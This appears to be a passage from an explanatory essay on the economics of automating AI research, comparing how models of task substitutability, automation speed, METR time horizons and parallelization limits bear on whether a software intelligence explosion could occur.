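The catalogue would need to include the cost of running AI as well as staff time, or automated tasks would seem to cost almost nothing. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, AI labour and computing power for experiments, which would supply part of this information. The comparison would also need to follow a fixed set of automated tasks, because newly automated tasks would change the share whatever the elasticity. That could be difficult when automation moves quickly. Chan and colleagues cite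 a report from Anthropic that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

Randomised trials address the problem that people who adopt AI differ from those who don't. Demirer and colleagues cite field experiments in which autocomplete made developers about 26% more productive. They also cite METR's early 2025 trial, in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% less productive. These trials measured performance on coding tasks, so they help to estimate m but provide little evidence of how much a faster coder adds to a finished project.

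A trial to measure σ would record how research teams divide their time, give a random half of them AI for certain tasks, and have judges rate the finished research without knowing which teams had AI. The speedup would need to be large to distinguish between values of σ. If the AI-assisted tasks have a weight of 30% and become three times as productive, total output rises by 25% at σ = 0.5 and by 39% at σ = 1, a difference that noisy ratings of research quality could easily hide. With a tenfold speedup, the gains are 37% and 100%.

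METR has suggested taking away workers' AI access for a month with some probability, to find out how much they would actually give up to keep it. But trials that withhold AI are becoming more expensive, because the work takes longer and longer without it. A month is also too short to complete most research projects, so a trial to measure σ would probably have to last much longer.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random amounts of computing power, which avoids this problem because nobody has to work without AI. But the experiment would measure the elasticity between cognitive labour and research compute, not between tasks.

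## Projections in which the automated share keeps rising

The limit on research output depends on the share of tasks AI can do. If AI can do 90% of research tasks and σ is 0.5, output can reach at most 100 times what people would produce alone. If AI then learns half of the remaining tasks, leaving people with 5%, the limit rises to 400 times. So a σ below one stops an acceleration only if AI takes over the remaining tasks too slowly to sustain it.

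Under the earlier formula for this ceiling, (1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ)), each halving of the human-only share, 1 − α, multiplies it by 2^(1/(1 − σ)). That is a factor of 2 at σ = 0, 4 at σ = 0.5 and 59 at σ = 0.83. In growth rates,

growth rate of the ceiling = (rate at which the human-only share shrinks) / (1 − σ)

The slow growth Jones and Tonetti project comes from the same expression, which gives 2.4% a year at their automation rate and σ = 0.3. Raising σ to 0.5 would give 3.4%, while automating ten times as fast with σ still at 0.3 would give 24%.

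### Feedback loops between software, hardware and the economy

Davidson and colleagues model a network of sectors in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software and chips supply more AI effort, which improves software and chips further. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

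A simplified version with only software and hardware research shows how the condition works. Let AI effort be proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. If σ is one and AI does a share α of the tasks in both fields, a 1% rise in AI effort raises research output by α percent. Let r_S and r_H be the returns to research in software and hardware, meaning the percentage by which each technology eventually improves when research output rises by 1%. The original 1% rise in AI effort then leads to a further rise of α · (r_S + r_H) percent, and growth explodes if

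α · (r_S + r_H) > 1

Davidson and colleagues put the threshold at 17% automation when AI automates only software and hardware research. In the simplified version, this threshold implies combined returns of about six. Semiconductors could account for most of these returns, since Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply returns of about five for semiconductors alone. If AI automates tasks in all sectors, the economic loop becomes stronger and the threshold falls to 13%.

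In one simulation, AI automates all of software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and technology becomes infinite within six years. The 5% can matter a great deal. If software returns are about one, fully automated software research is right at the threshold by itself, and automating 5% of hardware research adds 0.25 to the left-hand side of the condition.

Both thresholds and the six-year simulation assume that σ is one. Under that assumption, if 5% of tasks are automated, a millionfold rise in AI effort would double research output, and another millionfold rise would double it again. At σ = 0.5, no rise in AI effort on the same 5% could increase output by more than 11%. Software research would be unaffected because it has no human tasks left, but the other sectors' contribution would soon run out unless AI kept taking over more of their tasks.

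### How fast automation must advance

When σ is below one, Davidson and colleagues' result holds only if automation advances fast enough, and the ceiling formula gives roughly the pace required. At σ = 1, with the automated share fixed at 17%, each 1% rise in AI effort raises research output by 0.17%. With σ below one, the human tasks eventually limit output, which can then grow only as fast as the ceiling. For output to keep growing by the same 0.17%, the human-only share must shrink by (1 − σ) · 0.17 percent for each 1% rise in AI effort. Automation must therefore take over 18% of the remaining human tasks with each tenfold rise in AI effort at σ = 0.5, or 24% at σ = 0.3.

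The next table shows the automated share needed to match the research output from a fixed 17% share at σ = 1. It uses the research capacity formula from the section on effective researchers.

| AI effort relative to human effort | Research output relative to people alone | Share needed at σ = 1 | Share needed at σ = 0.5 | Share needed at σ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 1.6 | 17% | 24% | 28% |
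| 10 times | 2.3 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| 1,000 times | 5.1 | 17% | 56% | 68% |
| 1 million times | 17 | 17% | 75% | 86% |

These shares are well short of full automation, even after AI effort has grown enormously. An elasticity of 0.3 therefore makes an explosion harder but does not rule it out. However, the required share keeps rising. If automation stalled at 75% with σ at 0.5, research output could not exceed 16 times what people would produce alone. The shares also apply to hardware research, where much of the remaining work involves laboratories and factories. If AI takes longer to learn that work, the acceleration will come later than in the six-year simulation.

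### Two conditions for an explosion in AI research

Tadepalli leaves out hardware and the wider economy to ask whether software progress alone could sustain an acceleration. In this model, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, α. It can also improve in efficiency, which is the amount of research work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

Efficiency includes some improvements that people would normally call capability. If a model writes better code at the same cost, that counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task. Capability rises only when AI learns a task it could not do before.

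Suppose a 1% rise in the level of technology, A, raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the human-only share by μ percent. Computing power and the number of people stay fixed. Research output then has two limits:

- **Total effort.** Output cannot exceed the sum of AI and human effort, which eventually grows in proportion to A^η.
- **Human tasks.** Output cannot exceed the ceiling, which grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1 − σ)).

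The growth rate of technology is δ · R^λ / A^β, so it keeps rising only if R^λ grows faster than A^β. Since R cannot outgrow either limit, an explosion requires both

λη > β (efficiency) and λμ/(1 − σ) > β (capability)

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, AI does an enormous amount of work on the tasks it can do, while the tasks that still need people slow research down. If capability is the only one to improve fast enough, a nearly fixed amount of AI effort is spread over more and more tasks. For example, if AI supplies nine times as much effort as people, research output can never exceed ten times the human level, even if AI can do 99.9% of the tasks.

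The level of technology has no natural unit, so η and μ can't be measured directly. But when research effort and technology both grow steadily, βg_A = λg_R, where g_A and g_R are their growth rates. Substituting this into the two conditions gives two ratios that Tadepalli can estimate:

efficiency returns = (growth rate of efficiency) / g_R

capability returns = (rate at which the human-only share shrinks) / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

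An explosion requires both to be above one. Tadepalli measures research effort by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 in logarithms. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 in logarithms. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, just above the threshold.

### Task length as a stand-in for the automated share

Capability returns are harder to estimate because there is no public catalogue of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses task length instead. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

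Converting AI's time horizon into an automated share requires assuming that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that are longer, that each task counts in proportion to the hours it takes people, and that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution. Above some length, the share of work in tasks longer than T is then proportional to T^(−k), so each doubling of the time horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. With Tadepalli's estimate of 1.31 for k, that fraction is 60%.

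Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days, a growth rate of 1.93 a year in logarithms. Some of that growth came from larger training runs, which could not keep growing in an explosion with fixed computing power. Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to better software. The human-only share therefore shrinks at 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or about 1.16 a year, which leaves less than a third of it after one year. Dividing by the growth of research effort gives

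capability returns = 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / ((1 − σ) × 0.86)

Each 1% increase in cumulative research effort raises the ceiling on research output by about 1.35% at σ = 0, 3.45% at Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, and 7.9% at 0.83. At the baseline, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient and cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5. That cut raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

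The human-only share shrinks almost 70 times as fast as in Jones and Tonetti's model of the whole economy. The difference between an elasticity of 0.3 and one of 0.61 is small by comparison, so the two projections differ mainly because they use different speeds of automation. One speed is estimated from ChatGPT's account of industrial history and the other from tests of AI models.

### Why the elasticity explains so little

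To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli draws all six inputs from ranges of plausible values 200,000 times and checks both conditions each time.

| | Median | 95% interval | Draws above one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. Slow efficiency progress alone prevents an explosion in another 37%, slow capability progress alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The median capability return is well below the baseline of 3.45 because the simulation mostly draws lower values for σ and k.

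Learning the true value of σ would remove only 2% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 45% for the rate of efficiency progress and 24% for the other five inputs together. The elasticity matters little because it doesn't appear in the efficiency condition, which is usually the harder one to meet. At the baseline values of the other inputs, the capability condition holds even at σ = 0.

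The elasticity still matters, despite the 2% share. With Tadepalli's ranges for the other inputs, an explosion occurs in about a third of draws when σ is fixed at zero, and in 56% when σ is fixed at one, because the capability condition then always holds. The elasticity also affects how much research gets done before an explosion or a slowdown.

The 45% for efficiency reflects a real disagreement between sources. Tadepalli averages four estimates, giving half the weight to one based on the prices of running models and a sixth to each of the others. Used one at a time with the same staff growth, they give these efficiency returns:

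| Basis of the estimate | Efficiency growth per year (logarithms) | Efficiency returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of running models at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models to a fixed level | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image classifiers to a fixed level | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

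The simulation almost never uses a value as low as the last estimate, about 0.09, because Tadepalli averages the four estimates and then draws from a range around the average. If the simulation instead treated each source as possibly correct, some draws would be near 0.09, and an explosion would be nearly impossible in those draws. The low estimate may be the relevant one if most past improvements depended on ever-larger training runs, since training compute would stay fixed in a software intelligence explosion. Even with the averaging, lowering the baseline efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

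### When the elasticity matters again

The capability condition holds at every elasticity only if automation is as fast as in Tadepalli's baseline. The table below shows capability returns under slower automation, with the other inputs at their baseline values. Returns below one rule out an explosion.

| Assumption about automation | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
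| Tadepalli's baseline | 1.35 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.45 | 7.9 |
| Time horizon doubles every 196 days | 0.90 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| More of the work is in long tasks (k = 0.52) | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Rate from Anthropic's own figures | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 2.2 |

METR's estimate of a 196-day doubling time covers the whole of 2019 to 2025. Tadepalli prefers the faster rate since 2023 because companies have mainly used AI for research in that period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. The faster rate is reasonable for a short forecast, but the trend could change again. The model also relies on the assumption that each 1% rise in technology always removes the same percentage of the remaining human work.

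The doubling time is fairly robust to errors in the human data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the trend to allow for failed human attempts and tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although systematic errors could move the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Tadepalli's calculation uses only the growth rate, so errors in the time horizons matter less. One untested source of bias is that METR may have used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

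Human working time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through much of the easy range in 2023 and 2024, so the trend since 2023 may overstate how fast they will progress on longer tasks.

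### The evidence on long tasks

The value of 1.31 for k comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The longest took people 18.5 hours, while a real research project can take months. METR rates 31 tasks in its suite at eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of them under test conditions.

The estimate of k rises with the task length at which the tail is taken to start, from 0.52 for tasks above one hour to 0.73 above two hours and 1.31 above four hours. It would stay the same if the Pareto assumption held throughout. The rise could occur because the test suite has too few long tasks, which would make long work look rarer than it is. In that case, the true k could be much lower than 1.31. If k were 0.52, each doubling of the time horizon would automate 30% of the remaining work, compared with 60% at 1.31, and an explosion would require σ above about 0.46.

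Tadepalli also checked real software work. METR's early 2025 trial with open-source developers gives a k of 1.87, but METR asked them to submit tasks of no more than two hours, which excluded most long work. Published figures for 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations give 1.34. However, that estimate counts tasks instead of hours, and most of the tasks have little to do with AI research.

A larger sample of test tasks would solve only part of the problem, because METR chose its tasks to test AI at many levels of difficulty, and the mix of task lengths may not match the mix in researchers' actual work. A company's project records would be better evidence, especially if they showed how many hours researchers spent on work that took weeks or months.

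### Benchmark tasks and real research

According to Tadepalli's fitted curve, a model with a time horizon of 16 hours could do about 88% of research work. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Yet Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's work that AI completed with only high-level supervision had reached just 26% in August 2026.

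The rise in the automated share from 1% in March gives a rough check on the speed of automation. The share of work not automated fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a logarithmic rate of about 0.7 a year. Tadepalli's time-horizon method implies about 2.5 a year before removing the part due to larger training runs. The last row of the table above uses the lower rate and still attributes 46% of it to software. With these values, capability returns are just below one at σ = 0.61, and an explosion requires an elasticity of at least about 0.63.

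This check covers five months at one company, and a task that needs closer supervision may still be one that AI can do. Automation may also speed up after a slow start. But the check shows that the elasticity could be decisive if real research is harder to automate than benchmark tasks.

There are good reasons to expect such a gap. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Its human testers know little about the project beforehand, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new contractor than for an experienced employee. METR also found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole, and it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

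In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from an expanded set of tests that included longer and more open-ended tasks. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of their designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their performance on tasks with checkable answers kept improving quickly.

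Judging which research is worth doing may therefore be hard for AI even when the task is short. Tadepalli's method would count a two-hour judgement as automated as soon as the time horizon passed two hours. If tasks like this made up 5% of research and AI never learned them, the human-only share would stop shrinking at 5%. Research output could then reach at most 72 times the human level at σ = 0.3, 400 times at σ = 0.5 and about 2,200 times at σ = 0.61. None of these elasticities would produce a sustained explosion, but the burst of progress before the limit would depend heavily on σ.

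### Measuring research effort once AI contributes

Staff numbers are a good proxy for research effort only while people do nearly all the research. That was a fair approximation for most of the period Tadepalli's data covers, but it is becoming less accurate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal performance data, staffing records and training compute. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

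AI now supplies some of the research effort, so future estimates of the returns to research will be too high if they divide this faster progress by staff growth alone. Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check the calculation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Faster progress while computing power is growing doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating if that growth stopped.

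### Experiments and parallel work

Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, which companies have expanded even faster than their staff. Counting it as a research input would raise the growth rate of research effort from 0.86 to about 1.15, which would lower efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80.

The effect is larger if experimental compute stays fixed during the explosion. If this compute combines with cognitive labour at an elasticity of one and accounts for two thirds of research spending, both returns are also divided by three. At the baseline, efficiency returns fall to about 0.27 and capability returns to 0.86, so neither condition holds. If better algorithms reduced the compute needed for experiments at the same rate as the compute needed for cognitive labour, efficiency returns would rise only to 0.80. Including experiments could therefore reverse the baseline result even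 if the elasticity between tasks stayed the same.

Both 2026 models also assume that doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the effort already is. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible for very large numbers of AI researchers, because research can be split into only so many useful tasks that run at the same time. If λ falls as the AI workforce grows, efficiency and capability returns fall too. The essay still describes a technological explosion as probable after research is automated, though this constraint may delay it.

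Other omissions make Tadepalli's model too cautious. It treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. The human-only share also never reaches zero in the model. If AI learned every research task, human work would no longer limit progress, and σ between tasks would no longer affect whether an explosion occurred. That would then depend on efficiency progress and on whether experiments could keep up.

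## Whether one constant elasticity can describe research

A CES function has the same elasticity whether AI supplies a tenth as much research effort as people or a thousand times as much. Several economists have built models in which the elasticity changes as AI effort grows, and others have built models that no single elasticity can summarise. All of these models can usefully be compared with the CES result for half-automated research at σ = 0.5. In that case, 1,000 times as much AI effort as human effort gives four effective researchers for each human researcher, and further AI effort adds almost nothing.

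### Substitutes, then complements, then substitutes again

*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) divides a complex task into two sub-tasks. The elasticity between the sub-tasks is constant and below one, so neither can replace the other. Within each sub-task, people and programmable machines are substitutes, and in the simplest version they are perfect substitutes. Economists call this a nested CES function because one CES function sits inside another.

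The elasticity between people and machines then depends on how much machine effort there is. As in Tadepalli's model, people and machines are perfect substitutes while people work on both sub-tasks. Once machines do all of the first sub-task, the elasticity drops to that between the sub-tasks. If only people can do the second sub-task, the elasticity stays at that level and output has a ceiling. If machines can also do the second sub-task, even badly, it eventually becomes worthwhile to use some of them for it as machine effort grows. People and machines are then perfect substitutes again, and output no longer has a ceiling.

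Suppose research consists of two equal sub-tasks, σ between them is 0.5, and a unit of AI effort matches a person on the first. The table compares an AI that cannot do the second sub-task with one that does it at 1% of human productivity.

| AI effort relative to human effort | Effective researchers per human, AI can't do the second half | Effective researchers per human, AI does it at 1% of human productivity |
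| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 4.0 | 36 |
| 1 million times | 4.0 | 33,000 |

People and AI are complements only while AI effort is between one and ten times human effort. A lower elasticity between the sub-tasks narrows this range. At σ = 0.3, it ends at about four times human effort, because work on the second half is so scarce that even very poor work on it is worth having.

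A projection can change ninefold depending on whether AI is unable to do a task or very bad at it. The table is based on the assumption that a hundred units of poor work add up to one unit of good work. That may be reasonable for searching the literature, but a hundred poor judgements about which experiment to run may be worth less than one good one. For tasks like that, the column with the ceiling is the better one to use.

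Making AI good enough to take over the second half could also be expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) found that increasing data, computing power and model size all by 1% improved performance by less than 1% in nearly all the small and medium-sized computer-vision systems it analysed.

The historical evidence for these stages is mixed. Growiec cites one analysis in which the US elasticity between capital and labour has fallen since the 1980s, as the model predicts for partial automation, and two others in which it has risen. A rise would fit the last stage, but Growiec thinks that stage is very unlikely to have begun.

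### How an elasticity of 10 can fall almost to zero

An elasticity can also change because it averages over producers that work in different ways. In 2025, Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI estimated what would happen if AI multiplied the remote workforce by 1,000. About 34% of tasks could be done remotely. For the optimistic case, Barnett used an elasticity of 10 between remote and in-person tasks, based mainly on how the US economy coped when about a third of the workforce went online during the COVID-19 pandemic. Output would rise 300-fold in that case, but only 1.5- to 3-fold with an elasticity of 0.5.

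A critic replied with an economy of two firms, one of accountants and one of bricklayers. Remote work makes up 75% of the accountants' inputs and 25% of the bricklayers'. Each firm needs remote and in-person work in almost fixed proportions, with an elasticity of 0.01, but customers switch between the two firms' products very easily, with an elasticity of 44. For the economy as a whole,

elasticity = w · 44 + (1 − w) · 0.01

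The weight w measures how differently the two firms use remote work, taking their sizes into account. It starts at 0.23, which gives an elasticity of about 10, the same as Barnett's. As remote work gets cheaper, customers shift to accounting and the in-person workers follow them. Once nearly everyone works in accounting, few workers are left to move, so w approaches zero and the elasticity falls towards 0.01. Output stops growing at about 2.3 times its starting level.

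The critic chose extreme numbers, but the problem is general. The pandemic estimate has a similar weakness. The tasks that went online were the easiest to move there, so they provide little evidence about the rest.

Researchers can switch between approaches too. Suppose two approaches to a problem are equally good, AI can do 75% of the tasks in one and 25% in the other, and σ is 0.5 within each. As AI effort grows, everyone moves to the first approach, where the ceiling is 16 effective researchers per human. That is four times the benchmark, even though AI can do half the tasks on average across the two approaches. But an elasticity measured during the move could greatly overstate later gains. If someone measured a σ of 2 then and applied it to half-automated research, they would wrongly predict that a thousandfold AI effort gives 532 effective researchers per human.

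### A falling elasticity in computer vision

Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, project a similar fall for AI that interprets images. The elasticity in their model is between AI and human labour. Automating a task has a fixed cost, for training or fine-tuning a model, and a running cost each time the model does the task. A firm automates a task only if it does the task often enough to recover the fixed cost.

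They estimated both costs from a fine-tuning experiment, applied them to vision tasks across the US economy and matched the model to how many firms used the technology in 2023. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the current rate, 23% of firms, with 60% of employment, will use it by 2035. At first, many tasks are close to the point where automation pays, so a small fall in price greatly increases the use of AI and the elasticity is above one. Later, fewer such tasks remain and the elasticity drops below one. Labour's share of income falls in the first period and recovers in the second. A draft from March 2026 puts the total gain in output at only about 7% by 2075.

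This fall is a projection from a calibrated model, and nobody has observed it yet. It is still a reason to be careful with early data on AI in research, because the easiest tasks to automate come first. The fixed cost may matter less for language models, which can do many research tasks without special training. But a laboratory that needs a model for one unusual kind of microscope image has to weigh that cost just as a small firm does.

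In the model of effective researchers, the automated share depends on price and scale. A projection that uses a high elasticity from the early years would overstate later gains, and one that fixes the automated share would leave out the tasks that become worth automating as computing gets cheaper.

### When the qualities of tasks multiply

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) multiply together the qualities of all the tasks in a job. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. A machine does a task at a fixed quality, which frees the worker's time for the others.

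Suppose a research project has ten tasks, and AI takes over five of them and does them as well as people did. Each remaining task gets twice as much time, so output rises by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that output can rise even if the machine is somewhat worse than the person was. In this example, the machine would have to be at least half as good as the person to keep output from falling below its original level. If AI took over nine of the ten tasks, it would have to be at least 77% as good.

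Multiplying the tasks together implies an elasticity of substitution of one between them, which a CES function can also have. But doubling the time on every task doubles output in the CES functions used for research, while here it multiplies output by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The number of effective researchers is therefore ambiguous. The 32-fold gain matches the output of 32 people working on separate projects, but one person with 41% more time for every task would also achieve it.

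In this model, increasing the amount of AI effort also does little by itself. If quality means the probability of doing a task correctly, it can't exceed one. With ten tasks at 90% each, a project succeeds 35% of the time. Perfect AI on five of them raises this to 59%, and perfect work on all ten raises it to 100%, less than a threefold gain. A thousand times as much AI effort helps only if it improves the work, for example by producing many attempts from which someone can pick the good ones. Similarly, Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that people's freed time raises output when more attention improves the remaining tasks.

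Because each task's quality affects the value of the others, firms may also automate several tasks at once even if AI improves smoothly. The human-only share of research would then fall in jumps, unlike the steady decline in Tadepalli's model.

### The order of the steps

People often have to check AI's work, and the time this takes depends on how the tasks are connected. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a workflow as a sequence of necessary steps. A person checks the result when AI does a single step, but when AI does a chain of consecutive steps, the person checks only the last one. A longer chain saves checking time but is more likely to fail, and a failed chain has to start again.

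One of their examples has two steps that AI does fairly well, with a 70% success rate, and two that it does badly, with a 30% success rate. If the easier and harder steps alternate, using AI takes more of people's time than doing the work by hand, so people do all four steps themselves, which takes 28 units of time. If the two easier steps are next to each other, AI does both with one check, and the total falls to about 24. The gain from AI therefore rises from zero to about 15% when the order changes, even though the automatable share looks the same.

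A difficult step can also be worth automating because of the steps next to it. In another example, AI succeeds at the middle step of three only 30% of the time. Giving AI all three steps still takes just 15.6 units of human time, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to either the human or the AI, depending on which is better at it.

Because this model already treats AI effort as free, multiplying it by 1,000 doesn't change output, which is limited by the time people have for checking. Greater reliability can raise output by reducing that checking. In the four-step example, perfectly reliable AI would need a single check of 3.5 units, so output per hour of human time would rise eightfold. Projections based only on the number of AI researchers would miss this effect. The gains from reliability are also uneven, and small improvements may do little until AI becomes reliable enough for a longer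 chain of steps.

Demirer and colleagues tested these ideas on two datasets, one covering occupations and the other 525 groups of business processes. AI did neighbouring steps more often than chance would predict. Among workflows with the same share of automatable steps, those in which the steps were scattered used less AI. A language model supplied the order of tasks for the occupations, but the pattern also appeared in the business processes, whose order practitioners had recorded. Neither dataset covers research projects or measures how much output rose.

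*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper by Philip Trammell, gives another reason why early automation may seem disappointing. Doing one task often makes a person better at related ones, so in Trammell's account people keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. For example, a scientist might still analyse some data by hand to keep a feel for it. Automating the first few tasks in a related cluster therefore adds little or nothing to output in this account, while automating the rest adds more.

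### Limits on how much research can run at once

Even if AI did every research task, some work would have to wait for earlier results. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) adds an input called parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. Whichever is scarcer, research effort or the capacity to use it in parallel, limits progress.

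Suppose a field can use at most ten times its current human research effort at once, and better tools double that limit every year. AI effort starts equal to human effort and grows fivefold a year, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario. Total effort reaches the limit after about two and a half years. After four years, AI and people together supply about 626 times the original effort, but the field can use only 160 times.

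The long-run result depends on how fast the limit rises. If it keeps up with research effort, the usual models still apply. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology, Trammell expects a slower explosion. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate.

Nobody knows which case is right. Trammell thinks a lack of research effort has usually been the tighter limit, so historical growth rates contain little information about the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. AI researchers could be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code, records and context immediately. They could also become more intelligent, which a limit on numbers doesn't prevent. To measure this limit, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined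 problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

### A Jones-style function at constant compute

Another proposal would drop the CES function for research compute and cognitive labour, and use a form based on Charles Jones's work on the growth of ideas:

rate of progress = δ · A^(1 − β) · (A^κ · K)^c · (A^η · L)^λ

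K is research compute and L is research labour. A^κ and A^η are the factors by which better algorithms increase the effective amount of each. With K and L constant, growth accelerates if cκ + λη is greater than β. The argument for this form is that a CES function describes how inputs combine at one moment, while an intelligence explosion depends on how new ideas improve later research.

That is a fair description of a CES function by itself, but Whitfill and Wu had already put one inside a growth equation with this kind of feedback. The Jones-style form also assumes an elasticity. It multiplies powers of K and L, which makes it a Cobb–Douglas function, so the elasticity between compute and labour is one. If compute has a weight of two thirds and stays fixed, a thousandfold rise in cognitive labour raises research output tenfold, whereas a σ of 0.7 would limit the rise to 2.6-fold.

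The proposal is more useful for separating κ from η. Whitfill and Wu came to accept that the elasticity does not affect the condition for an explosion if κ and η are equal, so measuring these parameters could matter more than choosing between the two functions.

### The case for keeping CES

A CES function needs only one number to describe how easily inputs replace each other, and it gives simple formulas for ceilings and thresholds. Growiec uses CES functions to build a model in which the elasticity changes, and calls the form "a convenient analytical device".

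A constant elasticity can also describe a whole economy or field even if none of its parts works that way. Demirer and colleagues show that when each firm needs inputs in fixed proportions, the firms' combined production can still follow a CES function with an elasticity below one. When prices change, different firms find AI worthwhile, so the overall mix of inputs changes although no firm changes its own. The result requires strong assumptions, including that all firms organise their work in the same way and differ only in how effectively they use AI. In *Puttyclay Automation*, Martinez derives conditions for a similar result with machines of different vintages. But in that model the distribution of technology determines the CES parameters, so a large change in technology could also change the elasticity.

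CES is easiest to defend for small changes in the mix of inputs. At any given mix of two inputs, a CES function can match the true level of output, each input's share of cost and the elasticity, so its error is small as long as the mix stays nearby. Projections that multiply AI effort a thousandfold move the mix far from that starting point. In the next table, the inputs start with equal shares of cost and human effort stays fixed. In every row, the elasticity is 0.7 for the first tenfold rise in AI effort and the value shown after that.

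| Elasticity after the first tenfold rise | Output after a 10-fold rise | After a 1,000-fold rise | After a millionfold rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 55 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 29 | 18,000 |

Even perfect data on the first tenfold rise couldn't distinguish these cases. After a thousandfold rise they differ by a factor of ten, and after a millionfold rise by a factor of more than 6,000. A constant elasticity is reasonable for forecasting the effect of somewhat better AI tools, but using it for a thousandfold rise requires the extra assumption that it stays constant over a range nobody has observed.

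A more complicated function wouldn't solve this problem. The existing data barely identify one elasticity, and a function with two elasticities and a switching point would require estimating at least two more parameters from the same data. It might fit the past slightly better, but its elasticity at a thousand times today's AI effort would still come from the modeller's choice of function.
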